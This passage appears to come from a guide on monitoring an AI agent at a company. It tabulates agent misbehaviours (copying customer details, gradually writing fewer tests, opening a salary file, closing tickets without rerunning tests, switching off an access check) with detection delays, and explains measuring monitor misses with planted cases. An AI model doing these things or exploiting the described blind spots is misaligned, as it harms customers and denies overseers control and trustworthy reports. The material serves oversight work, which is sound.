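| It copies five customers' details in every run | Total of customer records read | one day |
| It gradually writes fewer tests | CUSUM on runs without new tests | about ten days once the average has shifted by 10 runs a day |
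| It opens the salary file | Small model, comparing the trace with the task | hours, if the model recognises it |
| It closes a ticket without running the tests again | Ticket system, which requires a passing result | none, because the ticket stays open |
| It switches off the access check and restores it | Trigger on any change to the check | minutes |

The salary file is the least certain case, because it depends on a model's judgement. The total cost is also uncertain, because the estimate assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the large model also flagged 20% of the small model's false alarms, staff would get about two alerts a day instead of one every five days, and investigating them would cost $375 a day instead of $33.

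### Measuring what the scheme misses

The company can estimate how much it misses by planting test cases. Staff create runs that contain known misbehaviour, using invented customers in a copy of the company's systems, and send them through the same logger, triggers and monitors as real runs. The people who review alerts learn that a case was planted only after they have judged it, in time to avoid a full investigation.

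In an invented example, two cases a week add up to about 100 a year. Recording how far each case gets shows where the scheme fails.

| Stage | Planted cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 100 |
| Fully recorded in the log | 98 |
| Flagged by a trigger, a count or the small model | 93 |
| Confirmed by the large model | 84 |
| Correctly handled by staff | 80 |

The large model loses nine cases, more than any other stage, so the company should start by improving that model's instructions. Buying more storage could recover at most the two cases that the log lost.

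A hundred cases give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the scheme catches 80 of them, its true rate for such cases is probably between 71% and 87%. The estimate for each kind of misbehaviour is much less certain, because there are only about 17 cases of each. The scheme could catch every case of one kind and still miss up to about one in six in the long run.

Planted cases also help with the problem Axelsson described. At the assumed base rate, a genuine bad run occurs only about once every ten days. With two planted cases a week, most alerts that reach staff are worth taking seriously. The company must exclude planted cases from its incident counts, or the agent will appear to misbehave several times as often as it does.

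The main weakness is that staff can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and their versions may be easier to spot than real ones. Independent reports provide a partial check. Suppose the monitors find 20 real incidents in a year and employees separately report ten, eight of which the monitors also found. The monitors caught 80% of the incidents that employees noticed, and if they caught the same share of all incidents, the total was about 25. This estimate is too low if monitors and employees tend to notice the same obvious cases. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported, which is encouraging but provides little evidence of how well it catches misbehaviour that employees would not notice.

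Staff should turn each real incident that the scheme misses into a new planted case. They should rerun the old cases whenever the company changes the agent, a monitor or the logging software, because any of these changes can stop the scheme from catching a case.
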